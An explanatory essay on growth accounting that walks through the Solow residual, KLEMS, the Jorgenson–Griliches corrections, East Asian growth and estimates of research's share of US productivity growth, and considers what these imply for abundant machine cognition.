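# Ideas, energy and capital in historical growth, and what they imply for machine cognition

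## How does growth accounting work, and where does thinking appear in it?

Growth accounting splits the growth of an economy's output into a part due to more machines and buildings, a part due to more and better-trained labor, and a remainder that these measured inputs don't explain. Economists use it to understand how incomes have risen since the Industrial Revolution. *Growth Accounting* (Hulten, 2009) starts from Angus Maddison's estimates that world income per person rose from $651 in 1820 to $5,145 in 1992, after growing only about 15 percent in the previous three centuries.

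Economic historians disagree about what drove that rise. Some give most of the credit to ideas, meaning knowledge of how to produce things, which many people can use at once. Others stress coal, steam power and the gradual accumulation of machinery. The dispute now matters in practice because computers do a growing amount of information processing. If thinking became abundant while energy, machines and physical labor did not, the gain in output would depend on how much each input contributes and how well one can replace another.

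### The basic equation

Everything that buyers spend on a country's output is income for somebody. Let Q be the quantity of output and p its price, L the hours worked and w the hourly wage, K the amount of capital (machines, buildings, software) and r the cost of using one unit of it for a year. Then pQ = wL + rK. In *Total Factor Productivity: A Short Biography*, Hulten (2001) starts from this identity and supposes that output doubles while labor and capital stay the same. At the old prices, the left side doubles but the right side doesn't change, so the right side has to be multiplied by a scaling factor to keep the two equal. That factor is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of combined input.

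In 1957 the economist Robert Solow gave the factor a firmer meaning by starting from a production function, a rule that links inputs to the output they can produce:

$$Q = A \cdot F(K, L)$$

More capital or labor moves the economy along F. A rise in A shifts the whole function, so that the same inputs yield more. In growth rates this becomes

$$g_Q = s_K\, g_K + s_L\, g_L + g_A$$

where each g is a yearly growth rate, s_K and s_L are the cost shares of capital and labor (the fraction of total cost that goes to each), and g_A is the growth of TFP. No statistician observes g_A directly. It is what remains after subtracting the other terms, and economists therefore also call it the residual.

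Suppose an invented country has output worth 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to the owners of capital. Over a year output grows 3 percent, capital 4 percent and labor 1 percent. Capital contributes 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 percentage points and labor 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points, which leaves 0.8 points for TFP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports similar American figures for 2025, with private nonfarm output up 2.6 percent and TFP up 0.8 percent.

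We can use the same numbers to break down growth in labor productivity, or output per hour. If labor grew only through longer hours, output per hour grew 3 − 1 = 2 percent. Capital per hour grew 3 percent, so at a weight of 0.4, capital deepening contributed 1.2 percentage points. The other 0.8 is again TFP.

### Why cost shares serve as weights

The correct weights in the equation are output elasticities, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1 percent. Economists can't observe these directly, but under certain conditions they can infer them from prices. A firm in a competitive market keeps hiring until the last hour of work brings in what it costs. In the invented country, 1 percent more labor costs 0.6. If that labor is worth what it costs, output rises by 0.6 on a base of 100, or 0.6 percent, so the elasticity equals labor's cost share.

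The argument fails where firms have market power. If they charge 20 percent more than the cost of producing one more unit, the extra labor still costs 0.6 but its product sells for 0.72, so a weight of 0.6 is too low and the error ends up in the residual. Hulten concedes that Solow's method cannot correct for this using prices and quantities alone. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, extend the accounting to economies with markups, taxes and similar distortions, but their calculation is more complicated. The standard version also assumes constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles output), which lets the statistician assign to capital all income not paid as wages. In *Measuring Productivity* (2001), a manual for national statistical offices, the OECD acknowledges that these conditions often fail but treats them as a reasonable approximation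 to many markets.

The size of the change also matters. A wage is evidence about the last hour hired, but very poor evidence about what would happen if half of all hours vanished or one input became a hundred times as plentiful. Hulten describes the resulting estimates as "local" to the path the economy actually followed. Statisticians handle gradual drift by updating the weights every year, averaging each year's share with the previous year's, but this doesn't help with a jump far outside experience.

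Most firms own their machines and pay no visible rent for this capital, so statisticians impute one. Ignoring taxes and changes in asset prices, the yearly rent is the asset's price times the sum of the rate of return and the rate of depreciation. With a 5 percent return, a $100 server that loses 30 percent of its value a year costs $35 a year to use, and $100 of building that loses 2 percent costs $7. A dollar of servers therefore gets five times the weight of a dollar of building.

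### Why energy drops out

Suppose a bakery sells bread for 100. It spends 35 on flour, 5 on electricity and 10 on services such as bookkeeping. It also pays 35 in wages and 15 for the use of its ovens and premises. Its gross output is 100. Its value added, which is gross output minus everything it bought from other firms and used up, is 50.

National totals use value added because the bakery's electricity bill is also the power company's revenue, so adding up both firms' sales would count the electricity twice. Summed over all producers, value added equals GDP. Because value added subtracts purchases such as electricity from output, those purchases must also be left out of the inputs. Under the definitions in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook chapter for the official American figures, a TFP measure that uses value added has only capital and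 labor as inputs.

The accounts include a power station's turbines in the capital total and its engineers' hours in the labor total, but they have no term for the amount of energy the country used. If a country doubled its use of coal, the effect could enter the accounts only through extra capital, extra labor or a larger residual.

An alternative keeps gross output on the left and gives every purchased input its own term. Economists call it KLEMS, for capital, labor, energy, materials and services:

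$$g_{Q} = s_K g_K + s_L g_L + s_E g_E + s_M g_M + s_S g_S + g_A$$

All five shares are now fractions of gross output, so energy has a weight of 0.05 in the bakery. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses KLEMS for detailed industries, while the OECD's productivity database relates value added to labor and capital and has no energy term.

The choice between gross output and value added greatly changes the size of the residual. For Finland's machinery and equipment industry in 1990–98, the OECD manual gives TFP growth of 2.7 percent a year on gross output and 7.8 percent on value added. Both figures are correct because they measure the same gain against different totals. In the bakery, a saving worth 1 is 1 percent of gross output and 2 percent of value added. In the Finnish industry, value added was only 37 percent of gross output. Hulten prefers the gross-output version for single industries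 because the value-added version implies, improbably, that better technology never gets more output from a given amount of energy or materials.

### Where thinking is recorded

KLEMS has a line for energy, but neither version of growth accounting has one for thinking. Cognitive labor, meaning paid human work that consists of processing information and needs no physical presence, is spread across several entries, each of which also includes other things.

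Growth accounting includes most thinking in hours worked. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity Release Technical Notes*, the agency sorts hours by age, education and gender and weights each group by its share of the total wage bill. It does not sort them by occupation or task, so a forty-year-old woman with a degree who drafts contracts is in the same group as one who fills teeth, though only the first could do her job remotely.

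Education and experience enter through a second term, labor composition, which many economists call labor quality. If graduates work half of 100 hours at $40 an hour and others work the rest at $20, graduates earn two thirds of the wage bill. When five hours move from the second group to the first, graduate hours rise 10 percent and the others fall 10 percent, so wage-weighted labor input grows by about 3.3 percent. Total hours haven't changed, so all of that growth counts as labor composition. The term captures thinking only to the extent that schooling and age go with higher pay, and it also includes the higher pay of a skilled welder.

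Growth accounting treats some thinking as capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts software, research and development, and artistic originals such as films and books as assets, alongside trucks and warehouses. A programmer's work can therefore appear in the accounts twice, first as hours of labor and later as a stock of software that yields capital services. Which thinking counts as capital is partly a bookkeeping decision, and statisticians long treated research as a running expense. Hulten reports that when Corrado, Hulten and Sichel reclassified a broad list of intangibles as investment, the accounting change alone cut measured American TFP growth for 1995–2003 by nearly a quarter, from 1.42 to 1.08 percent a year.

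Growth accounting attributes the growth that capital and labor don't explain to total factor productivity (TFP). In theory, TFP captures ideas that cost their users nothing, such as a method that one firm copies from another. In practice, it also includes economies of scale, shifts of resources between firms, idle capacity and measurement error. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956. TFP is therefore not a measure of everything ideas contribute, or of ideas alone, because some of it comes from other sources and paid-for research is largely counted in capital and labor already.

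Machine cognition, the same kind of work done by computers, is also spread across several categories. A company's own servers and software are capital. A subscription to an AI model is a purchased service, so it drops out of value added, as the bakery's electricity does, and the provider's chips and staff are counted as capital and labour. When a firm spends $100 million on developing its own model, redesigning its processes and retraining its workers, much of that counts as operating cost, whereas the same sum spent on a factory would count as investment (Sytsma, 2025, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*).

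Sytsma also expects that when AI tools lift novices toward the level of experienced staff, the gain will show up as higher labor quality. That is doubtful under the official American method. A novice with an AI assistant has the same age, gender and schooling as before, so unless hiring or relative wages also shift, the method attributes the extra output to capital or TFP.

Theoretical models can divide the inputs differently, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (September 2026) gives thinking its own term. In its model, output is Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where K is everything that performs physical actions, including computing hardware and robots, and G combines human cognitive work H with AI. The model treats K and G as complements, so more of one is worth little without more of the other. How little depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, which does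 not appear in the growth-accounting equation.

### How easily one input replaces another

That number is the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which firms raise their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 percent. Below 1 the inputs are complements, above 1 they are substitutes, and Growiec and Muck call the difference crucial for long-run growth. The usual way to put σ into a production function is the constant-elasticity (CES) form, which Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced to economics in 1961:

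$$Y = \left[a\,X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)\,Z^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here X and Z are inputs, both initially set to 1, and a is X's initial share of costs. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = X^a Z^(1−a). Now suppose X grows a hundredfold while Z stays at 1.

| σ | Output if X starts at half of cost | Cost share of X afterwards, same case | Output if X starts at a fifth of cost |
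|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 1% | 1.25 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 50% | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 91% | 7.8 times |

With σ = 0.5 and equal starting shares, output cannot double however much X grows, because Z limits it. A hundredfold increase in X achieves nearly all of the possible gain. It also lowers the price of X relative to Z ten-thousandfold, so X ends up with 1 percent of total cost. With σ = 2, the same increase lowers the relative price only tenfold, and X comes to account for most of total cost. At σ = 1, the changes in price and quantity offset each other exactly, so the cost shares stay constant whatever happens to technology. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives this restriction as a reason for the move to CES functions.

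An accountant who fixed the weight on X at its starting share of one half would get a tenfold rise in every row. Fixing the weight would hardly matter for a 1 percent increase in X, because output grows by about half a percent under all three values of σ. Ordinary yearly data can therefore be about equally consistent with abundant thinking doubling output and with it multiplying output by thirty.

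A decomposition can answer two questions. The first is which inputs grew and how much of output growth they account for at the prices of the time. Good data and the basic equation are enough to answer it. The second is what would have happened without one cause of growth. This counterfactual depends on σ and on how the other inputs would have responded. Better technology raises incomes, and some of the extra income goes into new machines, which are counted under capital in the accounts, as the OECD manual warns. If the invented country had no TFP growth and nothing else changed, its output would grow 2.2 percent instead of 3. If capital growth also slowed in step with output, the loss would be 0.8 divided by labor's share of 0.6, or 1.3 points, and growth would fall to about 1.7 percent.

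## How much US growth came from capital, and how much from the residual?

Between 1909 and 1949, output per hour in the American private nonfarm economy roughly doubled, from 62 cents to $1.27 in constant prices. In his 1957 article, Robert Solow divided that rise between capital and everything else, the residual. He calculated the residual for each year and chained the results into an index of A, which rose 81 percent. Dividing $1.27 by 1.81 gives 70 cents, which is what an hour of work would have produced with the capital of 1949 and the methods of 1909. Capital therefore accounted for 8 cents of the 65-cent rise and the residual for the other 57, or about seven eighths. Most later studies use growth rates instead, and on that measure the residual's share is about five sixths.

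Solow called the residual technical change, but he defined that as "any kind of shift in the production function" (quoted in *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*). He measured labor in hours without adjusting for education, so the spread of high schools raised his residual just as a new machine tool would.

### Measuring the inputs better

Jorgenson and Griliches (1967) argued in *The Explanation of Productivity Change* that the residual was mostly measurement error. They started with conventional figures for the American private economy in 1945–65 and corrected them step by step.

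| After correcting for | TFP growth, % a year | Share of output growth explained by inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (initial estimate) | 1.60 | 52.4% |
| Adding unlike inputs and outputs together | 1.49 | 54.3% |
| Prices of buildings and machines | 1.41 | 61.0% |
| Hours that workers and machines actually ran | 0.96 | 71.6% |
| Rental weights for each type of capital | 0.58 | 82.7% |
| Workers' schooling | 0.10 | 96.7% |

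The price correction addressed a flaw in how statisticians valued investment. They deflated most construction spending by the cost of builders' labor and materials, so the figures missed any extra building that came from greater efficiency. For machinery, Jorgenson and Griliches replaced the official price index with the one for consumer durables, which rose more slowly. They thought this correction was still too small. Consumer prices for new cars rose 62 percent between 1947 and 1959, but only 31 percent after an adjustment for quality.

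The rental weights are the ones described earlier. To account for schooling, they weighted men's hours by the relative pay of each education group. The correction for running hours was less secure, because they had data on how intensively manufacturers used their electric motors and assumed that all capital in the economy followed the same trend. They called this treatment of utilization the study's most serious weakness.

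Edward Denison replied in *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* (1969), published in the US government's *Survey of Current Business*. He pointed out that the starting year lowered their estimate of TFP growth, because measured productivity fell sharply as the economy returned to peacetime production. From 1948 to 1965 their own series shows TFP growing 0.74 percent a year. Even for 1950–62, the period Denison had studied, they got only 0.30 percent, compared with his 1.37, and the motor-based adjustment was the largest single reason for the gap. If a factory adds a night shift, its machines do more work even though it has no more of them. Whether that counts as more capital or better management is partly a matter of definition.

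Jorgenson and Griliches held that people accumulate knowledge as they accumulate other capital, by paying for it. They therefore did not take a small residual to mean that knowledge was unimportant, only that little growth came from ideas nobody had paid for.

### The official figures

American statisticians now weight capital by rental prices and adjust hours for education and age, but they still find a sizeable residual. The Bureau of Labor Statistics breaks down growth in output per hour as follows (private nonfarm business, percent a year; figures may not sum exactly because of rounding).

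| Period | Output per hour | Capital deepening | Labor composition | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2000–07 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 1987–2025 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

So capital deepening and TFP contributed about equally, whereas Solow attributed seven eighths of growth in output per hour to the residual. Roughly two thirds of capital deepening's contribution in 1987–2024 came from information-processing equipment, software, research and other intellectual property, which are closely tied to ideas.

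A later release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2026), covers total output rather than output per hour. TFP's contribution to private business growth rose from 0.72 percentage points a year in 2019–22 to 0.97 in 2022–25, and capital's rose from 1.03 to 1.13. Information and communication technology industries accounted for 0.15 points of the 0.25-point rise in TFP's contribution. Three years is too short to separate a lasting change from the pandemic recovery.

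In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, the research group Epoch AI reports that US labor productivity grew about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. By its estimate, capital deepening supplied around half of that growth, and TFP grew 0.8 percent a year. Epoch AI uses this split to argue that AI will create more value by automating work in general than by automating research.

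### Capital that follows technology

As in the invented country earlier, growth without any rise in TFP would have been more than 0.8 points lower, because firms bought some of the capital in response to better technology. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the return on a unit of capital is capital's share times output per unit of capital:

$$r = s_K \frac{Q}{K}$$

If TFP rises by 1 percent and the capital stock stays the same, output per unit of capital rises by 1 percent, and so does the return on capital. Some investments that weren't worth making become profitable. Firms add capital until the return falls back to what investors require, which returns the ratio of capital to output to its original level. Higher productivity also raises wages, which gives firms another reason to use more machines per worker.

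Suppose this adjustment is complete, so that capital and output grow at the same rate. Write q for output per hour and k for capital per hour, and leave out labor composition:

$$g_q = s_K\, g_k + g_A$$

With a constant capital–output ratio, g_k equals g_q. Substituting and rearranging gives

$$g_q = \frac{g_A}{1 - s_K}$$

At a capital share of 0.4, TFP growth of 0.8 percent produces growth of 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33 percent, because capital grows along with output. The initial 0.8 percent increase in output leads to 0.8 percent more capital, which adds 0.32 percent to output, which leads to more capital again, with each addition smaller than the last. Including this effect, TFP growth accounts for 1.33 of the 1.9 points of growth, or about 70 percent. Under the standard split, it accounts for 0.8 points, or 42 percent.

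The capital–output ratio has not in fact been constant, but it has moved slowly. In the official figures for 1987–2025, output per unit of capital fell 0.4 percent a year. Capital per hour grew 2.5 percent and contributed 0.9 points, which implies a capital share of about 0.36. Reworking the decomposition with that share gives 1.4 points to TFP and the capital it induced, 0.5 to labor composition and its induced capital, and only 0.2 to the rise in capital relative to output. (These sum to 2.1 rather than 2.0 because the published figures are rounded.)

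The calculation assumes that TFP growth affects investment but investment doesn't affect TFP growth. In Kenneth Arrow's model of learning by doing, firms become more productive by installing and using new equipment, so less investment would mean fewer ideas. If that effect is large, 70 percent is too high. Jorgenson and Griliches thought it was small because the private return on investment explained nearly all of capital's contribution in their accounts, but that inference depends on their disputed residual.

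Induced investment also weakens the step in Epoch AI's argument that treats capital deepening and research as separate sources of growth, because any TFP growth that comes from research also induces investment in capital. It does not affect Epoch AI's other main point, that firms spend about twenty times as much on labor in general as on research labor.

### Ideas that arrive inside machines

In the model so far, A raises the output of every machine, old or new. But many improvements come only with new machines. A faster chip does nothing for a computer built last year, so a firm has to buy a new computer to benefit. Economists call this embodied or investment-specific technical change. Improvements that raise output from existing inputs are called neutral technical change.

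Economists can use prices to tell the two apart. *The new view of growth and business cycles*, a 1999 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, explains that a better machine has the same economic effect as a cheaper way of making an existing one. If equipment improves while the technology for making consumption goods stays the same, the quality-adjusted price of equipment falls relative to the price of consumption goods. The rate of that fall measures the embodied change.

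Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, built a growth model with a neutral technology term and a separate term for the efficiency of new equipment. They solved for its steady growth path, set its parameters to match the American national accounts, and calculated how much postwar growth each term would generate. The equipment term accounted for most of the growth.

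Some invented round numbers show how a modest equipment share can produce such a result. Let equipment earn 20 percent of income and structures another 20, let equipment become 3 percent cheaper each year relative to consumption, and let neutral technology improve 0.4 percent a year. On the steady path, the value of both kinds of capital keeps pace with output, but the quantity of equipment grows 3 points faster because each dollar buys more. Growth in output per hour is then

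$$g_q = \frac{0.4 + 0.2 \times 3}{1 - 0.2 - 0.2} \approx 1.67$$

percent a year, of which cheaper equipment supplies 1.0 and neutral technology 0.67.

Suppose an accountant decomposes growth in the same economy, measuring output in consumption goods. If she adjusts equipment for quality, capital deepening contributes 1.27 points and TFP contributes 0.4. If she values machines at their cost in consumption goods and ignores the quality gains, capital deepening contributes 0.67 points and TFP contributes 1.0. Technology drives all the growth in this economy, but the split between capital and the residual depends on how she prices machines. Jorgenson and Griliches made a similar choice when they corrected prices. Real accounts give more mixed results, because better machines also count as output of the firms that build them and so raise TFP in those industries.

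Neutral and investment-specific technical change may not be separate forces. In *Business cycles with a common trend in neutral and investment-specific productivity*, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2010) found that TFP and the relative price of investment share a long-run trend in postwar American data. The two could therefore have a common cause, and a model in which one advances while the other stands still may describe something that doesn't happen. Hornstein and Krusell show that faster improvement in equipment can lower measured productivity for a while, because firms have to learn to use unfamiliar machines and statisticians miss some of the gain in quality.

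### East Asia

The clearest case of growth through accumulation comes from outside the United States. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan raised output per person by 6 to 7 percent a year for a quarter of a century, and many economists assumed that productivity had grown exceptionally fast. Young (1994) tested this assumption by measuring the inputs carefully in *The Tyranny of Numbers* (a working paper, published in revised form in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1995).

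The inputs had grown greatly. In Singapore, the share of the population in work rose from 27 to 51 percent between 1966 and 1990, and the share of workers with at least some secondary education rose from 16 to 66 percent. Investment rose from 11 percent of GDP in 1960 to 47 percent in 1984. Multiplying Young's growth rates for capital and labor by their cost shares gives this breakdown, in percent a year. The figures for South Korea and Taiwan leave out farming.

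| Economy | Output | Capital | Labor, including schooling | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| South Korea, 1966–90 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan, 1966–90 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

Young cites TFP growth of 4.1 percent a year in Japan and 1.4 percent in the United States in the decades before 1973, and 2.0 percent in Brazil from 1950 to 1980. By comparison, the East Asian rates are ordinary, except for Singapore's.

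Some of the numbers are uncertain. Young had to estimate Singapore's early construction from cement imports, and the country's statisticians had not adjusted 40 percent or more of manufacturing output for price changes. Singapore's government supplied unpublished data while "disagreeing with most of my analysis and all of my conclusions". Taiwan's official accounts assumed that civil servants were becoming more productive, and Young's correction for this lowered the country's estimated TFP growth from 2.4 percent to 1.9. But he could also explain why some earlier estimates were so high. A study that put South Korea's TFP growth at 4.1 percent a year had counted farmland as capital. Because the amount of land doesn't grow, including it lowered the measured growth of capital, while factories and equipment expanded by more than 10 percent a year.

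A more basic reply is that accumulation itself needs explaining. Park and Lau (2015) contrast Young's accumulation view with an assimilation view, which attributes growth to government policies that promoted exports and helped firms absorb technology. They cite their own estimates as support for the accumulation view, but only for the years before 1986.

One way to weigh this reply is to apply the formula for induced capital. In Hong Kong, capital grew only 0.7 points a year faster than output, so most of the investment just kept pace with the economy. If we divide TFP growth by labor's share, as in the American example, TFP accounts for about 90 percent of the growth in output per unit of quality-adjusted labor in Hong Kong, about two thirds in Taiwan and just under 60 percent in South Korea. Accumulation still explains most of the growth in total output, because many more people were working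 and they had more schooling. But Singapore is the only one of the four where it clearly explains the growth in output per worker.

Even for Singapore, the conclusion depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Young's figures imply that capital per unit of labor quadrupled in 24 years while output per unit of labor doubled. If σ is 1, the increase in capital explains slightly more than the whole doubling, so measured TFP growth is negative. If σ is 0.5, the same increase in capital with unchanged methods would have raised output per unit of labor by a factor of only about 1.7. New methods would then have been needed to keep the extra machines useful, even though measured TFP didn't grow.

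### Ideas without investment

Suppose TFP in the United States had grown 0.8 percent a year since 1988, but firms had invested only enough to replace worn-out capital and give new workers as much capital as existing ones. Capital per hour would have stayed the same. Leaving labor composition aside, output per hour would have risen 32 percent in 35 years, compared with 59 percent if investment had kept the capital–output ratio constant. Similarly, if new ideas doubled TFP overnight, output would double at once. At a capital share of 0.4, it would reach 3.2 times its old level only after firms had built enough capital to restore the old capital–output ratio.

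That is the favorable case, because it treats every idea as neutral. In the invented economy with improving equipment, growth would fall from 1.67 percent a year to 0.4 if firms could install none of the new designs. Replacing worn-out equipment with current models softens this a little. If a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, about two thirds of the stock is of newer design after ten years. If firms can't replace worn-out equipment at all, the economy shrinks. With capital wearing out at 5 percent a year and a capital share of 0.4, the loss of equipment takes 2 points a year off growth, more than twice the 0.8 points that TFP growth adds.

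Jorgenson and Griliches's original figures are the least encouraging, since they leave only 0.1 percent of annual growth, measured in percentage points, to ideas that nobody paid for. If knowledge is a form of investment, an economy that cannot invest will have few new ideas to use.

An economy's possible gain without new capital therefore depends on the kind of idea. A firm can use a better delivery schedule with the trucks it already owns, but it has to buy new trucks to benefit from a better engine.

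## How much productivity growth comes from deliberate research?

Total factor productivity (TFP) can rise because of a better engine, which usually comes from a research department, or a better delivery schedule, which may come from a dispatcher who noticed two half-empty trucks leaving for the same town. Only the engine shows up in statistics on research and development (R&D), and economists disagree about how much growth such research explains. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI credit it with half of American TFP growth since 1988, or only a fifth of the growth in output per hour. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, credits it with about half of all growth in American income per person since 1950. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from how they account for growth.

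### The case for a fifth

Erdil and Barnett use an official estimate that research financed by private firms added 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP between 1988 and 2022. For public research they use *The Returns to Government R&D* by Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), which at the time attributed a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points, to that research. The total of 0.4 points is half of TFP growth (0.8 percent a year) and 21 percent of labor productivity growth (1.9 percent a year).

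The official figure for private research, 0.2 points, leaves out much of the research's value. Suppose a drug company sells a new medicine, and a competitor studies it and develops a better one. The first company's earnings from the medicine are the direct return on its research, and the competitor's head start is a spillover. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) explains that the accounts already count the first company's laboratories and chemists as capital and labor. Calculating TFP therefore subtracts roughly the direct return, so the 0.2 points measure only spillovers. The Bureau's *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* tells users to count both effects if they want the total.

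The 0.2 is also partly an assumption. The bureau calculates it as

$$\text{contribution} = \rho\,\frac{\Delta R}{Q_{-1}}$$

where ΔR is the year's increase in the stock of research, Q₋₁ is the previous year's output, and ρ is the rate of return. The bureau sets ρ at 30 percent, based on studies of firms, industries and individual projects. If the stock grows by an amount worth 0.67 percent of output, the contribution is 0.2 points. A true return of 45 percent would make it 0.3.

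Estimates of the direct return vary. The 2012 note cites a calculation that treating research as investment would add 0.20 percentage points a year to measured GDP growth in 1987–2007, though it says this isn't an exact productivity contribution. The bureau now publishes an index of how much research capital adds to output per hour. In the *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* table on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, the index rises from 96.8 in 1987 to 100 in 2017, or about 0.1 percent a year. The yearly contributions FRED lists for 2020–24 average nearly 0.3 points. Erdil and Barnett's accounting puts all of this under capital deepening. Moving 0.1 to 0.2 points of it to research would raise research's share of productivity growth from a fifth to between a quarter and a third.

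### Public research

Fieldhouse and Mertens studied the research budgets of five federal agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They classified every major change in funding since the war and picked out those that were plausibly not a response to economic conditions. They followed productivity for 15 years after each change. The effect of nondefense research built up slowly. After 8 to 15 years, a change that raised the government's stock of research capital by 1 percent had raised TFP by about 0.2 percent.

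Some of that gain came through universities, roads and other public works that expanded after the research budgets did. Without the effect of public works, the elasticity is about 0.11. Because government research capital averages only about 6 percent of GDP, this elasticity means that an extra dollar of it adds roughly $1.80 to yearly output. *The Returns to Government R&D* estimates this return at 140 to 210 percent, a narrower range than the 150 to 300 percent in its original abstract.

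The estimated share of growth has also changed between versions. ITIF's *Govt R&D Appropriations Account for About One Quarter of Business Sector TFP* (2023), a summary by a Washington think tank, gives the one-quarter figure that Erdil and Barnett used. In the December 2025 version, Fieldhouse and Mertens put the share at one fifth for the whole postwar period.

| Period | TFP growth, % a year | Points from government research | Share |
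|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–69 | 1.98 | 0.48 | 24% |
| 1970–89 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 26% |
| 1990–2009 | 1.15 | 0.19 | 17% |
| 2010–21 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 22% |

Since 1990 the contribution has been 0.19 points, so Erdil and Barnett's 0.2 still holds for their period. But this figure excludes any contribution from defense research. Fieldhouse and Mertens set that effect to zero because their estimates ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive and they had no better number to use. They add that military spillovers may take longer than 15 years to appear. Military money supported the early computer and the internet, so zero is probably too low.

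The return on public research is very uncertain. The bureau's 2012 note assumed 10 percent, less than a tenth of what Fieldhouse and Mertens later found. It relied mainly on a single study of 16 countries and lowered that study's estimate because so much public research has no commercial purpose.

### Jones's accounting

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, approaches the question from a theory of where ideas come from. He writes income per person as

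$$y = \left(\frac{K}{Y}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}} A\,M\,h\,\ell\,(1-s)$$

where K/Y is the capital–output ratio, α is capital's share of income, and A is the stock of ideas. M measures how well the economy matches people and resources to uses, with 1 as the best possible score. Skill per worker is h, the share of the population in work is ℓ, and s is the fraction of workers who do research rather than make goods.

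A second equation, the idea production function, describes how A grows:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of ideas and R is the number of researchers. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. This is the core of semi-endogenous growth theory, in which steady growth requires ever more research effort. For the growth rate of ideas to stay constant, the two terms on the right have to offset each other, which gives

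$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_R = \gamma\, g_R$$

With γ at one third, research effort has to grow 3 percent a year to raise the stock of ideas 1 percent a year.

Suppose λ is 1, β is 3, ideas are growing 1 percent a year, and the number of researchers permanently doubles. Growth in ideas jumps to 2 percent. But the new ideas make further ones harder to find, and after about 14 years half of the extra growth is gone. Growth eventually returns to 1 percent, and the stock of ideas is 26 percent larger than it would have been. A bigger research sector raises the level of income permanently but raises growth only temporarily. Since the share of people doing research cannot rise forever, growth in the very long run depends on population.

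The United States has not reached that long run. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) breaks down growth in output per hour for 1950–93, and Jones's 2021 review does the same for income per person since 1950. Both measures grew about 2 percent a year.

| Source of growth, points a year | Output per hour, 1950–93 | Income per person since 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital relative to output | 0.1 | 0.0 |
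| Schooling | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| More of the population in work | – | 0.2 |
| Better use of talent | – | 0.3 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Growth in the number of workers | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last two rows together are the contribution of ideas. The figure for schooling is based on Americans gaining almost a year of education per decade, with each year raising wages by 5 to 7 percent. The figure for talent reflects falling discrimination against women and Black Americans, which let more people into the jobs they were good at. Jones warns that this estimate is very uncertain, because other work finds that manufacturing uses its resources less well than it used to.

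Ideas account for the remaining 1.0 point a year. In the review, Jones assumes that γ is one third and that the workforce grew 1 percent a year, so the growing number of workers accounts for 0.3 points and the rising share of researchers for the rest. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. In the earlier paper, Jones instead counted researchers in France, West Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. Their number grew 4.8 percent a year, of which 1.2 points came from a growing workforce and 3.6 from a larger share of workers in research. He then solved for the γ that made the parts add up, and got 0.27. He and Fernald got 0.38 in a similar way in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014).

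So neither calculation tests whether researchers produced the ideas. Both attribute to research whatever growth schooling, employment and the other terms fail to explain. If a country's TFP grew only because managers copied good practice from each other, but the country also happened to hire more scientists every year, Jones's method would credit the scientists. Jones checked how much this could matter and found that even if a quarter of growth came from causes outside the model, schooling and the rising share of researchers would still account for at least 60 percent. That is reassuring about moderate errors, but the figure of a quarter is a guess.

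### Reconciling the two accounts

Jones credits ideas with the growth from the capital they induce, while the standard accounts credit that growth to capital. Using the lower estimate of the direct return raises Erdil and Barnett's figure from 0.4 to 0.5 points. At Jones's capital share of one third, crediting research with the capital it induced multiplies this by 1.5, to 0.75 points, or about two fifths of productivity growth, compared with Jones's half. The match is rough because the periods differ and the 0.75 points still depend on the bureau's assumed 30 percent return. But more than half of the original gap between 0.4 and 1.0 points comes from conventions about what to count as capital.

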